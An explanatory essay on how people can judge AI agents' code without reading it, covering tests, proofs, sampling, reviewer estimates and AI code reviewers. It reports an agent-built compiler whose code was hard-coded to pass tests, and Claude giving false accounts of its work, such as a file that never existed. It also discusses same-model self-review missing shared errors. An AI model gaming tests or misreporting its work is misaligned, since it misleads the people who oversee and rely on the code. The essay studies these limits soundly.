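Instead of listing inputs and answers, a programmer can state a rule that should hold for every input and let a tool invent the inputs. Programmers call this property-based testing. One rule for the shop is that the checkout page and the invoice should always show the same total:

```python
from types import SimpleNamespace
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

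items = st.builds(
    SimpleNamespace,
    price=st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=3000),
    quantity=st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=3),
)

@given(st.lists(items, min_size=1, max_size=4))
def test_checkout_and_invoice_agree(item_list):
    order = SimpleNamespace(items=item_list)
    assert checkout_total(order) == invoice_total(order)
```

Hypothesis, a Python library, generates a hundred orders by default and checks the rule on each. The shop's four ordinary tests still passed after the later edit raised the limit to €60 on the checkout page only. The Hypothesis test would almost certainly have failed, because some of the generated orders would have fallen between €50 and €60. So a stated rule can protect against duplicated logic, but only if someone already knows that there are two copies.

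Stating rules can also reveal that nobody has thought the request through. A programmer might write the rule that adding a product never lowers the total, and the tool would soon report a failure. An order of €48 costs €52.95 with delivery, but adding a €2 product lowers the total to €50 because delivery becomes free. The code does what the managers asked for, and they have to decide whether they want this result.

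An agent that derives rules from its own faulty code may turn the fault into a rule. Zhao and colleagues found that this happens less often than one might fear. They asked each model to describe in words what a faulty method was supposed to do, then had it write tests from the description alone. On average, these tests exposed the bug in 73 of the 318 methods, compared with 45 when the model worked from the code and 52 when it had both. Withholding the code seems to help more than adding the description.

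### Changing the code to check the tests

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would fail if the code contained a mistake. A tool makes one small change to the code, runs the tests, undoes the change and tries another. If the tool changes the shop's delivery charge from 495 to 496, the €20 test fails. If it changes `>=` to `>`, so that an order of exactly €50 pays for delivery, both tests pass. The mutation score is the share of changes that make some test fail. The list of changes that no test caught is more useful, because it shows someone who has not read the code which behaviour the tests don't check.

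But mutation testing treats the current code as correct. If the agent applied the limit before discount codes and wrote thorough tests for that, its tests could catch every alteration and get a perfect score. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, used more than 100,000 tests by the same 11 models to study how well coverage and mutation scores predict whether tests find real bugs. Both scores were useful for comparing models when the code was presumably correct and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes. When the code might already be wrong, coverage became unreliable. The researchers could not use mutation testing in that case because it requires every test to pass at the start, which excludes the tests that expose an existing bug.

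For a change written by an agent, a high mutation score therefore means that the tests will probably fail if a later edit alters the code's current behaviour. This is useful, but it does not show that the current behaviour is what anyone wanted.

### Static analysis, staged release and proof

Static analysis covers every line, including lines that no test runs, and it can show that certain patterns are absent from the whole codebase, such as customer text going into a database command without a check. It cannot determine whether `t >= 5000` should be `t >= 6000`, because both are valid code. It also misses most code smells that span files. A clean result means that the tool found none of the problems its rules cover, though it may have missed some.

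With a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of customers first, perhaps 1%, and compares their experience with everyone else's. Real customers try combinations that no tester thought of, and real services are sometimes slow or unavailable. If the checkout page crashes for some of these customers, the company will know within hours and can roll the change back. But it will see only the problems that a person or a monitoring system is watching for. If a customer sees a price of €59.95 and is charged €55, nothing crashes and the customer has little reason to complain. Production data also reveal a fault only after some customers have encountered it. They contain almost no information about maintainability until somebody tries to change the code, when slow or faulty edits can be a sign of trouble.

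Formal proof offers the strongest evidence about behaviour. A person writes an exact specification, for example that every order's total is the sum of its items, plus 495 if that sum is below 5000. An agent or a programmer then writes a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks each step. The proof covers every possible order, while a test covers only one. Nobody has to read the code or the proof, only the specification, which is one sentence for this rule.

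A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so reviewers still have to judge whether the specification is right. A proof could succeed even if the specification omitted discount codes. It also wouldn't cover anything outside the specification, such as how long the page takes to load or what happens when the payment service fails halfway. Many of the things a shop wants, such as a page that customers find clear, are hard to state exactly. Proved code can also be a mess, although a programmer who later changes it will find out at once if it no longer meets the specification.

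### Reading a random sample

Reading a little of the code can reveal something about the rest, provided that chance decides which part to read. Suppose the shop's codebase has 2,000 functions, all by agents, and an engineer reads 60 picked at random and finds no fault in any of them. If a share *p* of all the functions is faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones is about

$$(1-p)^{60}$$

With *p* at 5%, this is 0.046, so if 5% or more of the functions were faulty, the engineer would have had less than a one in twenty chance of finding none. At the usual confidence of 95%, she can conclude that at most about 5% are faulty, or about 100 functions. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect.

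This assumes that the engineer notices every fault in what she reads, which no reviewer does. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average. If she catches a share *c*, the chance of finding a fault in any one function drops from *p* to *cp*, so the limit has to be divided by *c*:

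| Share of faults the reader catches | Faulty functions, at most | Out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 100 |
| Half | 10% | 195 |
| 35%, as in the large changes that Baum and colleagues tested | 14% | 280 |
| 12%, as with real defects in Apache code and no tool | 41% | 810 |

The last row is a harsh case, because those defects had already got past the project's own developers. But it shows that the catch rate can matter more than the sample size. A better reader, or more time per function, may help more than sampling another 60 functions.

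If each function has 25 lines and the reader covers 125 lines an hour, the rate Fagan recommended for private study, a sample of 60 functions takes 12 hours to read, and all 2,000 would take 400 hours. The size of the codebase hardly affects the percentage limit, so a clean sample of 60 would also give a limit of 5% for 200,000 functions, though 5% would then be 10,000 functions. Lowering the limit to 1% takes a clean sample of about 300 functions, or 600 if the reader catches half the faults.

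The estimate is unreliable if the engineer chooses the functions by convenience or lets the agent choose them. It also counts all faults equally, so the hundred functions that might be faulty could include the one that charges customers' cards. A company can address this by reading all of the riskiest code and sampling the rest. The estimate describes the codebase only on the day of sampling, and agents may change a large part of it within months.

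Reading functions one at a time would also miss the shop's two copies of the delivery rule, since each copy is correct. But the engineer can search the codebase for another version of each function in her sample, as a careful reviewer would have searched for `eur`. If 6 of the 60 duplicate other code, about 10% of all functions probably do, and the true figure is likely between 4% and 20%. Sampling is therefore one of the few ways to measure the maintainability of code that people have mostly not read.

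The same arithmetic applies to a staged release. If the shop processes 3,000 orders with the new version and none visibly fails, the rate of visible failures could still be as high as one in a thousand.

### Two independent reviewers

The sampling estimate needs a figure for how much a reader misses, and a second reader can supply one. Suppose two engineers read the same code separately. The first finds 12 defects, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second engineer has found 6 of the first one's 12, which is half. If he finds half of all defects, then his 10 are half of the total, and the code contains about 20. Together they found 16 different ones, so about 4 remain:

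| | Second reviewer found | Second reviewer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed | 4 | about 4 | about 8 |
| Total | 10 | about 10 | about 20 |

Biologists invented this method to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The fewer marked animals in the second batch, the larger the population must be. With *n*₁ animals in the first batch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimate is

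$$N = \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, reports that Basin applied capture-recapture to two software testers and that Eick and colleagues were the first to apply it to inspections. Eick's group could not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates felt right.

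The method assumes that every defect is equally easy to find and that reviewers find defects independently of each other, but neither is true of code. Even if two reviewers never speak, they will both tend to find the obvious defects and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the code really contains 30 defects, 10 obvious and 20 subtle, and each reviewer finds 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer then finds about 12, with about 7 in common, and the formula again gives 20. Together they have found about 17, so the estimate implies that 3 defects remain when there are actually 13.

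El-Emam and Laitenberger express the assumption as an odds ratio, which compares the second reviewer's odds of finding a defect that the first one found with his odds of finding one that the first one missed. If the reviewers are independent, the ratio is 1. In general, the number of defects that both missed is the ratio multiplied by the two numbers found by only one reviewer, divided by the number found by both:

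$$\text{missed by both} = \text{odds ratio} \times \frac{6 \times 4}{6}$$

With a ratio of 1, this gives the 4 in the table, and with a ratio of 3 it gives 12. The two reviewers' notes would be the same in both cases, so nobody can work out the ratio from them.

Briand and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents whose defects they knew, including a 17-page description of a cash machine with 29 defects. The inspectors were software professionals at NASA. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the versions they tried was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) proposes a correction based on how closely several inspectors' findings agree, which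 performed better than the older formulas in a numerical test.

A team that can spare only two engineers can still use the estimate to decide whether to inspect the code again. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated that decision and found that the best formula for two inspectors gave better results than the usual practice of never reinspecting. It is safest to treat "4 remain" as optimistic. Two copies of the same AI model would be a poor pair for this method because they are likely to overlook the same things.

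### Planted defects

Mutation testing measures tests by adding mistakes to the code, and a company can measure its reviewers in the same way. For example, if someone plants 20 defects without telling the reviewers where they are, and the reviewers find 14 of them along with 21 real ones, they have found 70% of the planted defects. If they also found 70% of the real ones, there were about 30 real defects, and about 9 remain. The person who planted the 20 defects then removes them all.

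Around 1970, Gerald Weinberg described planting bugs to train and motivate programmers. He took the idea from SAGE, an American air defence system, which did something similar to keep the people watching its radar screens alert. Harlan Mills used planted bugs to estimate how many other bugs a program contained, by applying the biologists' formula with the planted bugs as the marked animals.

The estimate is accurate only if the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones, and Briand and colleagues cite John Musa's argument that they are much easier. Consistent with this, reviewers found a larger share of Baum's mostly planted defects than of the real ones in the Apache library, although those experiments differed in other respects too. If the shop's reviewers found 70% of the planted defects but only 35% of the real ones, the code had 60 real defects, of which 39 remain.

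Chance adds more uncertainty. Reviewers who find 14 of 20 planted defects may have a true detection rate of about 46% to 88%, so even if the planted defects were perfectly realistic, there could be from 24 to 46 real ones. Planting more defects narrows this range. A coding agent can easily produce hundreds, and these might resemble the agent's own mistakes more closely than defects invented by a person, but this needs testing.

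An agent can also plant defects to measure the tests instead of the reviewers, without anyone having to read the code. The share of defects the tests catch is similar to a mutation score, but with more realistic mistakes. Neither measure helps find a misunderstanding that was in the code from the start, because both only test whether changes to the code's current behavior are caught.

### The agent's own account

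People who have not read the code often ask the agent about it. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) describes a 21,000-line program built this way, which recovers the format in which Apple's software stores and sends data. Claude wrote all of it over several weeks, along with 1,467 tests. Leith kept the transcripts of 25 sessions, and about a quarter of the 678 instructions in them were requests to explain the project.

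Leith then checked what Claude had said in reply. AI models split the replies into separate statements and compared about 3,900 of them with the code, the project's history and the results of running it:

| What Claude stated | Share that was accurate |
|---|---|
| A single fact, such as how many tests passed | 94% |
| How existing code works | 91% |
| Why something had gone wrong | 89% |
| A proposed fix | 79% |

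The last figure is too low because it includes fixes that the user decided not to adopt. Without them it rises to 93%. A reply usually contains several statements, so even with proposed fixes left out, between a fifth and a quarter of the replies contained at least one error. Claude and OpenAI's Codex scored the statements separately, and their results for each type of statement differed by at most two percentage points. A person who rechecked 400 of the verdicts agreed with nearly all of them.

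The errors are hard to spot without looking at the code. In one reply, Claude stated that certain functions ran "millions of times", half a minute after measuring that the busiest ran fewer than 300,000 times. In another case, the user couldn't find a file that Claude had mentioned, and Claude said the file was in its own separate workspace. The file did not exist, because every attempt to create it had failed.

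The most accurate statements in the table are also the easiest to check, since anyone can run the tests to confirm that they pass. An approver would most like to rely on the explanations of how the code works, because they could replace reading it, but someone has to read the code to confirm them. A summary can also be accurate in every sentence and still omit something important, such as `eur`, and these figures would not reflect the omission. The data come from one project and one user, so results may be better or worse for other agents and tasks.

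Leith also looked at 105 occasions when Claude wrote code and complete records survived. On 15 of them, its own tests caught an error before Claude saved the work. Only four of these errors were in the program, while eight were in the tests and three were old tests that Claude had forgotten to update. The count omits errors the tests missed, so the true error rate must be at least this high. Each time a test failed, Claude had to decide whether to correct the test or the program. An approver who sees only the final result, with every test passing, cannot tell whether Claude chose correctly.

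### Passing tests and being good code

The METR study is the best measure so far of how much tests miss. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. The agents had not written those tests, and people had checked them beforehand, so a misunderstanding shared between code and tests cannot explain the rejections. After adjusting for the good human changes that maintainers also rejected, the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests.

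Pedantry about style does not explain the gap either, because the result was nearly the same when METR also counted as successes any changes that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Much of the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 came from changes that would previously have failed the tests and now passed them, but whose code the maintainers would still not accept. So as models get better at passing tests, an approver can learn less from the tests about what is still wrong.

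The study is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they had one attempt and, unlike human authors, no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the code quality problems. But an approver who looks only at the test results gives no comments either, and would have merged all of these changes.

In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published an account of a much larger test. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents spent two weeks writing a compiler for the programming language C while almost nobody read the code. The compiler cost just under $20,000 and is 100,000 lines long. It can build a working version of the Linux operating system and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

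Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He wrote that the check on the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem. When the agents got stuck on Linux, he used a tool that compiled most of it with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter checks on every change. He also gave one agent the job of merging duplicate code, because models often reimplement code that already exists.

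Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, then read the result. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he called it a competent textbook implementation, like one a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He praised its design documents and found its overall structure sound. But he thought several choices were made to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem, and some code was hard-coded to suit the tests. He concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond the tests, and user reports appeared to confirm this.

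Lattner could see this because he read the code and had decades of experience with what a compiler needs. The 99% pass rate could not have revealed it, because code that fits the tests too closely passes them by definition. Carlini drew a similar lesson, writing that with autonomous agents "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done". He used to look for security holes in companies' products, and he was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never checked themselves.

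A compiler is also close to the best case for judging code without reading it. Programmers have spent decades collecting tests for C compilers, the right result is rarely a matter of opinion, and GCC was available for comparison. The online shop has none of this for a new feature. But when an agent rewrites a feature without meaning to change its behavior, the shop can compare it with the old version, much as a compiler can be compared with GCC, by running both on last month's orders and examining every total that differs.

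## Can another model do the reading?

Tests, staged releases and proofs reveal little about whether other people can maintain the code, and reading a random sample leaves most of it unread. A model can read every line of every change within minutes, and many teams now run an AI reviewer before a person approves the code. Whether the model can replace a human reader depends on which problems it detects and how much the approver can learn from its comments.

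### From a change to a list of comments

Early AI reviewers received only the changed lines, sometimes with a little of the code around them. They were quick, but like a person who looks only at GitHub's review page, they could not have known about `eur`. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a better reviewer, built for OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole codebase and could run the code. Training it specifically for review helped further.

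Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for the company's own tool, describes a review by several agents at once, each looking for a different kind of problem, such as faulty logic or a security hole. They read the changed lines and the code around them, with the rest of the codebase as context. If a coding agent had raised the shop's limit for free delivery to €60 on the checkout page but left it at €50 on the invoice, one of them might search for other uses of the old limit and find the invoice. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against what the code actually does, here perhaps by working out both totals for a €55 order, and discards the ones that don't hold up. The tool merges duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts each one as a comment on the relevant line. It doesn't approve or block the change. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

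Verification matters because a model can easily form a plausible suspicion from a function's name alone. Teams can make this step stricter with written rules, such as requiring a file and line citation for every claim about behaviour.

They can also use rules to widen the search. By default the tool looks for mistakes that would break the program in use and ignores formatting and missing tests, so it might let `format_price` through without comment. The shop could add a rule telling the tool to look for an existing function whenever a change adds a new one. Anthropic also offers a command that programmers run on their own machines and that, with some models and settings, looks for code that could be simpler or reuse existing code.

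### What the reviewer keeps to itself

An AI reviewer could list everything that might be wrong, but programmers would soon stop reading the list. Trębacz and colleagues therefore put precision, the share of comments that are right, ahead of recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. They want to maximise the expected value of each comment:

$$\text{value} = pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is right, *S* is what it saves if it is right, *V* is what a person spends checking it, and *F* is the harm of a false alarm.

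Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and the annoyance of a false alarm is equivalent to losing another five minutes. If the model assigns a 50% probability to the bug being real, the comment is worth 30 − 10 − 2.5 = 17.5 minutes. At 20%, it is worth 12 − 10 − 4 = −2 minutes, and the reviewer should leave it out. A poor variable name that will waste five minutes of someone's time next year is not worth reporting even at 100%.

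This rule is sensible when the person receiving the comments also reads the code. An approver who doesn't read it has a harder time, because when there is no comment, the line may be fine, the model may have missed a bug, or it may have suspected one but thought it too unlikely to mention. Code smells are the most likely to go unmentioned, since each one does little harm.

### Figures from the companies that build them

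Anthropic announced its tool in March 2026 with figures from its own use. The share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted it. The tool found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said they would not have caught it.

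The rise from 16% to 54% suggests that people had been letting many changes through with barely a remark. But the rise is in comments, and the tool may well have written most of the new ones. The 1% is harder to interpret, because engineers can ignore a wrong comment without pressing its thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of findings that engineers rated.

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues. An author who edits the code has usually taken the comment seriously, so this is better evidence that the comments are useful. Authors made no edit after almost half of the comments, although some of those comments may have been correct but too minor to act on. I would guess the true rate of wrong or pointless comments is well above 1% and well below half.

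### Bugs that reached claude.ai

These figures don't show what the reviewers missed, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, comes closer. The company went back over the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release.

Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer probably catches a larger share of ordinary bugs than of these. But Anthropic doesn't report its method, the number of incidents or the number of false alarms. False alarms matter because a correct warning among twenty wrong ones might not have prevented an incident.

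The other two thirds would have got past both the AI reviewer and the people. Growth in the volume of code can also soon cancel the gain from adding an AI reviewer. If the new changes are as risky as the old ones, a company that makes 50% more changes will release as many problems as it did before, since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

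Anthropic does not describe the bugs that the review would have missed, but it has published one case that might be typical. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why some users found Claude Code forgetful in the spring of 2026. Programmers meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the program clear it at every turn for the rest of the session. The change passed several human and automated reviews as well as the tests, and the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

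Anthropic then ran its review tool on the faulty changes again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant codebases, and the earlier Opus 4.6 did not. Better models with more context may therefore find some of the missing two thirds. But this was a single bug, and the engineers already knew it was there. In daily use, someone has to guess in advance which other codebases matter.

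### What programmers do with the comments

The evidence from open-source projects is less favorable to AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers code suggestions made by reviewers in 300 projects up to November 2025. Programmers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers.

A suggestion that programmers don't adopt may still be a good one. The researchers sampled 383 unadopted suggestions that someone had answered. In 28.7% of them, the suggested code was wrong or would have broken something. In another 24.0%, the programmer fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment was still useful. The rest included suggestions that programmers considered unnecessary, a matter of taste or work for later. People also find it easier to ignore a tool than a colleague who is waiting for an answer, and around 86% of the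 conversations that an AI reviewer opened ended after its first comments.

Adopted AI suggestions also made the code slightly more complicated. The usual measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the separate paths through a piece of code. On average, human suggestions lowered a file's total by 0.063 and AI suggestions raised it by 0.044, or about one extra path for every 23 suggestions. The increase may come from fixing defects, which often means adding a condition. The researchers classed 38% of the AI suggestions as concerning defects, against 2% of the human ones. Even so, a project that accepts thousands of such suggestions would end up with more code to maintain.

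*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares code review before and after AI in 207 projects, covering 1.02 million changes from May 2022 to February 2026. Decisions became faster in projects that began using agents as reviewers without first relying heavily on simpler language models. In those that took up agents quickly, decision time per thousand lines fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4. The researchers found no matching gain in quality.

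The study measured quality by "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a decision that takes more than two days. This is a weak measure, since about three quarters of the changes reviewed only by people had at least one smell. The main increase under AI was in a smell called Review Buddies, where the same reviewer looks at half or more of an author's changes. Any tool that reads every change will trigger it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers let more defects through, though it does show that faster approval isn't evidence of better review.

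### Benchmarks

A benchmark avoids the problem of ignored comments by comparing the reviewer's findings with a list of known problems. AACR-Bench has 200 changes from 50 open-source projects, with 1,505 comments that experienced engineers checked. The score combines precision and recall, so a reviewer that found every listed problem and nothing else would get 100%. Claude Code scored 11.6% with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. A specialised review tool running on the same model scored 25.1%, so the way a tool searches and filters can matter about as much as the model.

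These low scores may understate the models' ability, because the benchmark counts a comment as wrong if it isn't on the list, even if the problem is real. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, files on which people had made 447 useful comments. The model raised only 10% of the same points, but when the researchers examined a sample of its other comments, they judged about 40% to be meaningful.

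Maintainability is harder to put on a list. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) took 146 cases in which programmers had reorganised working Java code by splitting up a function or renaming a variable. They showed two 2025 models the code before and after each change and asked which version was better. Human reviewers preferred the new version. GPT-5 mini agreed with them in 91.8% of cases, and Llama 4 Scout in 82.9%.

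But the new version was always the expected answer and always came second, so a model that picked the second version every time would have scored 100%. The models also saw only the two snippets, and the test didn't require them to know what else was in the codebase, as a reviewer must to recognise `format_price` as a duplicate.

### When one model writes and reviews

Statisticians call it correlated error when two readers tend to miss the same defects. This also makes the two-reviewer estimate too low, and it is a particular worry when the same model writes a change and then reviews it.

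Some of an agent's mistakes are slips that the same model would probably catch on a second look. Others are errors the model makes consistently, such as misunderstanding how a library behaves or applying "orders of €50 or more" to the amount before discount codes. The same model will miss these in review because it will make the same error when it checks the code.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's changes contain 12 slips and 8 such misunderstandings, and that each review by the same model catches three quarters of the remaining slips and none of the misunderstandings. The first review finds 9 of the 20 defects. After two more reviews, about 8 defects remain, compared with about 3 if every defect were equally easy to find. Further reviews by the same model would not find the 8 misunderstandings. Running several agents in parallel has the same limit if they all use one model,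 although giving each a different task may help with slips.

A fresh session might remove some of the shared misunderstanding, since the reviewer doesn't see the reasoning that misled the author. Konstantinou and colleagues tried this with tests, and it only partly helped.

OpenAI has the most direct evidence, because one underlying model both writes and reviews code in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on problems people had already confirmed. It found a smaller share of them in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. In daily use, authors changed the code after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human changes.

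The gaps are modest, and Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But the known problems came from an earlier review model's comments, so the test set would not include a misunderstanding shared by the author, the earlier reviewer and the new reviewer. The experiment therefore cannot measure the most worrying kind of error. The team also watches for the worse possibility that a model learns to get around its own checks.

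AI products already review large numbers of their own code changes. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million changes by coding agents on GitHub and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). In 208,145 cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. The proportion varies widely by product. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot changes that got an AI review, while other products reviewed almost all of the Claude Code changes in the collection.

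Products don't necessarily review their own work more leniently. Three of the four reviewers that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare wrote 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on changes by their own product. But a few changes with very many comments accounted for most of the difference, and the changes were not matched for size or language. A reviewer that writes more comments also may not find more of the defects. Two products may run on the same underlying model, so choosing a reviewer from a different product doesn't guarantee different blind spots.

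Selvanayagam and Ghaleb write that they cannot test for shared failures, because their data include neither the models' identities nor a list of true defects. They propose testing for these failures by planting known defects in realistic changes and having the changes reviewed by the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one. Until someone has done this, using an unrelated model as the reviewer seems an easy precaution.

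### Reading the review and not the code

An approver who reads only the AI's comments can learn a lot from a specific one. If the comment is that a €55 order costs €59.95 on the checkout page and €55 on the invoice, anyone at the shop can check it by placing a test order. Each finding from Anthropic's tool comes with an explanation of why the tool flagged the problem and how it verified it. Several serious findings in one change are also a reason to have someone read the rest of it, because the AI has probably missed other problems.

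A review that finds nothing is much less informative. Suppose that 20 of every 100 changes contain a serious defect, and that the AI reviewer flags half of these and none of the sound changes. It passes 90 changes, 10 of them defective, so a clean review lowers the risk of a serious defect from 20% to 11%. If the reviewer flags only a third of the defective changes, the risk falls to about 14%. The review is worth its cost of $15 to $25, but it doesn't replace tests. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

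The approver also learns little about why the code is written as it is. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. The answers help a reviewer build what Naur called a theory of the program. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about improvements or defects, and a list of those doesn't contain such answers.

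Reading the AI's comments first can also affect people who do go on to read the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 professional developers reviewed small Java and Python programs with planted problems, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a review written by GPT-4, an older model. The median reviewer found half of the planted problems either way. GPT-4's reviews had already named 42% of them on average, so the people who started from one added little. They kept 89% of its points and mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned, while those who started from scratch commented on a wider spread of lines.

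In a third condition, the researchers gave reviewers a review that named every planted problem and presented it as a machine's work. Reviewers accepted nearly all of it but took an average of 57 minutes, compared with 42 without help, although the difference could be chance. They were also no more confident in the result. If people mostly keep what the machine gives them, their review will be about as good as the machine's. Today's AI reviewers are far better than GPT-4, so those reviews would improve, but nothing in the experiment suggests that people would search harder for problems a better tool misses.

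Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code themselves before looking at the AI's review, which keeps their judgment independent but saves no time. Someone who cannot read the whole change could still pick a few important lines and judge them before opening the AI's comments.

In many projects, agents seem to review a change before a person does. Zhong and colleagues found that when agents opened the review, or several agents took part, the agents usually posted a summary of the change and a person then added one short comment. In one such case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. Anthropic's tool leaves approval to a person, whereas Meta has a system that approves some changes automatically.

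## How do companies decide which changes a person must read?

Meta has written rules about which changes can go in without a human reader. In many projects, people skip the reading without any such rule. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews on 33,596 changes that coding agents had submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these changes, 61.4% had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that did, 58.8% had comments from AI reviewers only, 31.1% from both AI and people, and 10.1% from people only. So about 16% of all the changes had a recorded review by a person.

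### What the counts miss

A maintainer can read every line of a change and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues had to count such changes as unreviewed, because they could not tell a silent approval from no review. A human comment doesn't prove that someone read the change, either. The human comments they counted include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), and 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error. The counts also combine merged and rejected changes, though a maintainer who rejects a change at a glance has no reason to review it.

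In projects where the data included both agents' and people's changes, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the people's, so the counts don't mean that people ignore agents' work in particular. In the remaining projects, about three quarters of the agents' changes had no recorded review. Perhaps many of those projects consist of one or two people who run agents and merge the results themselves.

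Who wrote the change affected how people took part in its review. In projects with both human and agent authors, 25% of the reviewed human changes had comments only from people, compared with 8% of the agents' changes. A quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on people's changes.

Companies also seem to be drifting toward merging changes without review. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the number of changes they merged without any review rose by 31%. Osmani, a programmer and author of books on JavaScript, finds this figure the hardest to dismiss because nobody had decided to stop reviewing. He also points out that Faros profits from such worries.

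### More code than reviewers can read

At Meta, the number of lines per change and the number of changes per developer both rose sharply within a year, so a developer now submits about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting (Adams, Banga and colleagues, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026).

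Growth at Anthropic has been faster still. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines the company merged in May 2026, and Anthropic named human review as a new bottleneck. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from the company's share-sale filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September and that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times that of 2024.

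Three months earlier Anthropic had put the increase at eight times, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The earlier one counts merged code for the typical engineer, while the later one is an average, which a few people running many agents can raise. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing also doesn't define a contribution or give the amount of code that reaches customers without human edits. Anthropic also warns that lines of code exaggerate productivity.

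The number of changes is a better measure of the load on reviewers. In Anthropic's main codebase, it rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of that month. If all of them had shared the reading equally, including those who can't program, each would have had to read nearly six changes a day.

### How Meta filters changes

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is Meta's system for approving low-risk changes automatically. It first sorts changes by who or what wrote them, because the rules differ for each source.

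| Source of the change | What Meta checks about the source | How safe the risk score must be | Does an AI review each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that makes a fixed kind of edit | Engineers have approved the program | No limit | No |
| A program that uses a model to write its edits | Engineers have approved its set-up | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER, Meta's coding agent, following stored instructions | Record over the past 60 days, daily limit, list of banned instructions | Safest 20%, or 50% with a strong record | Yes |
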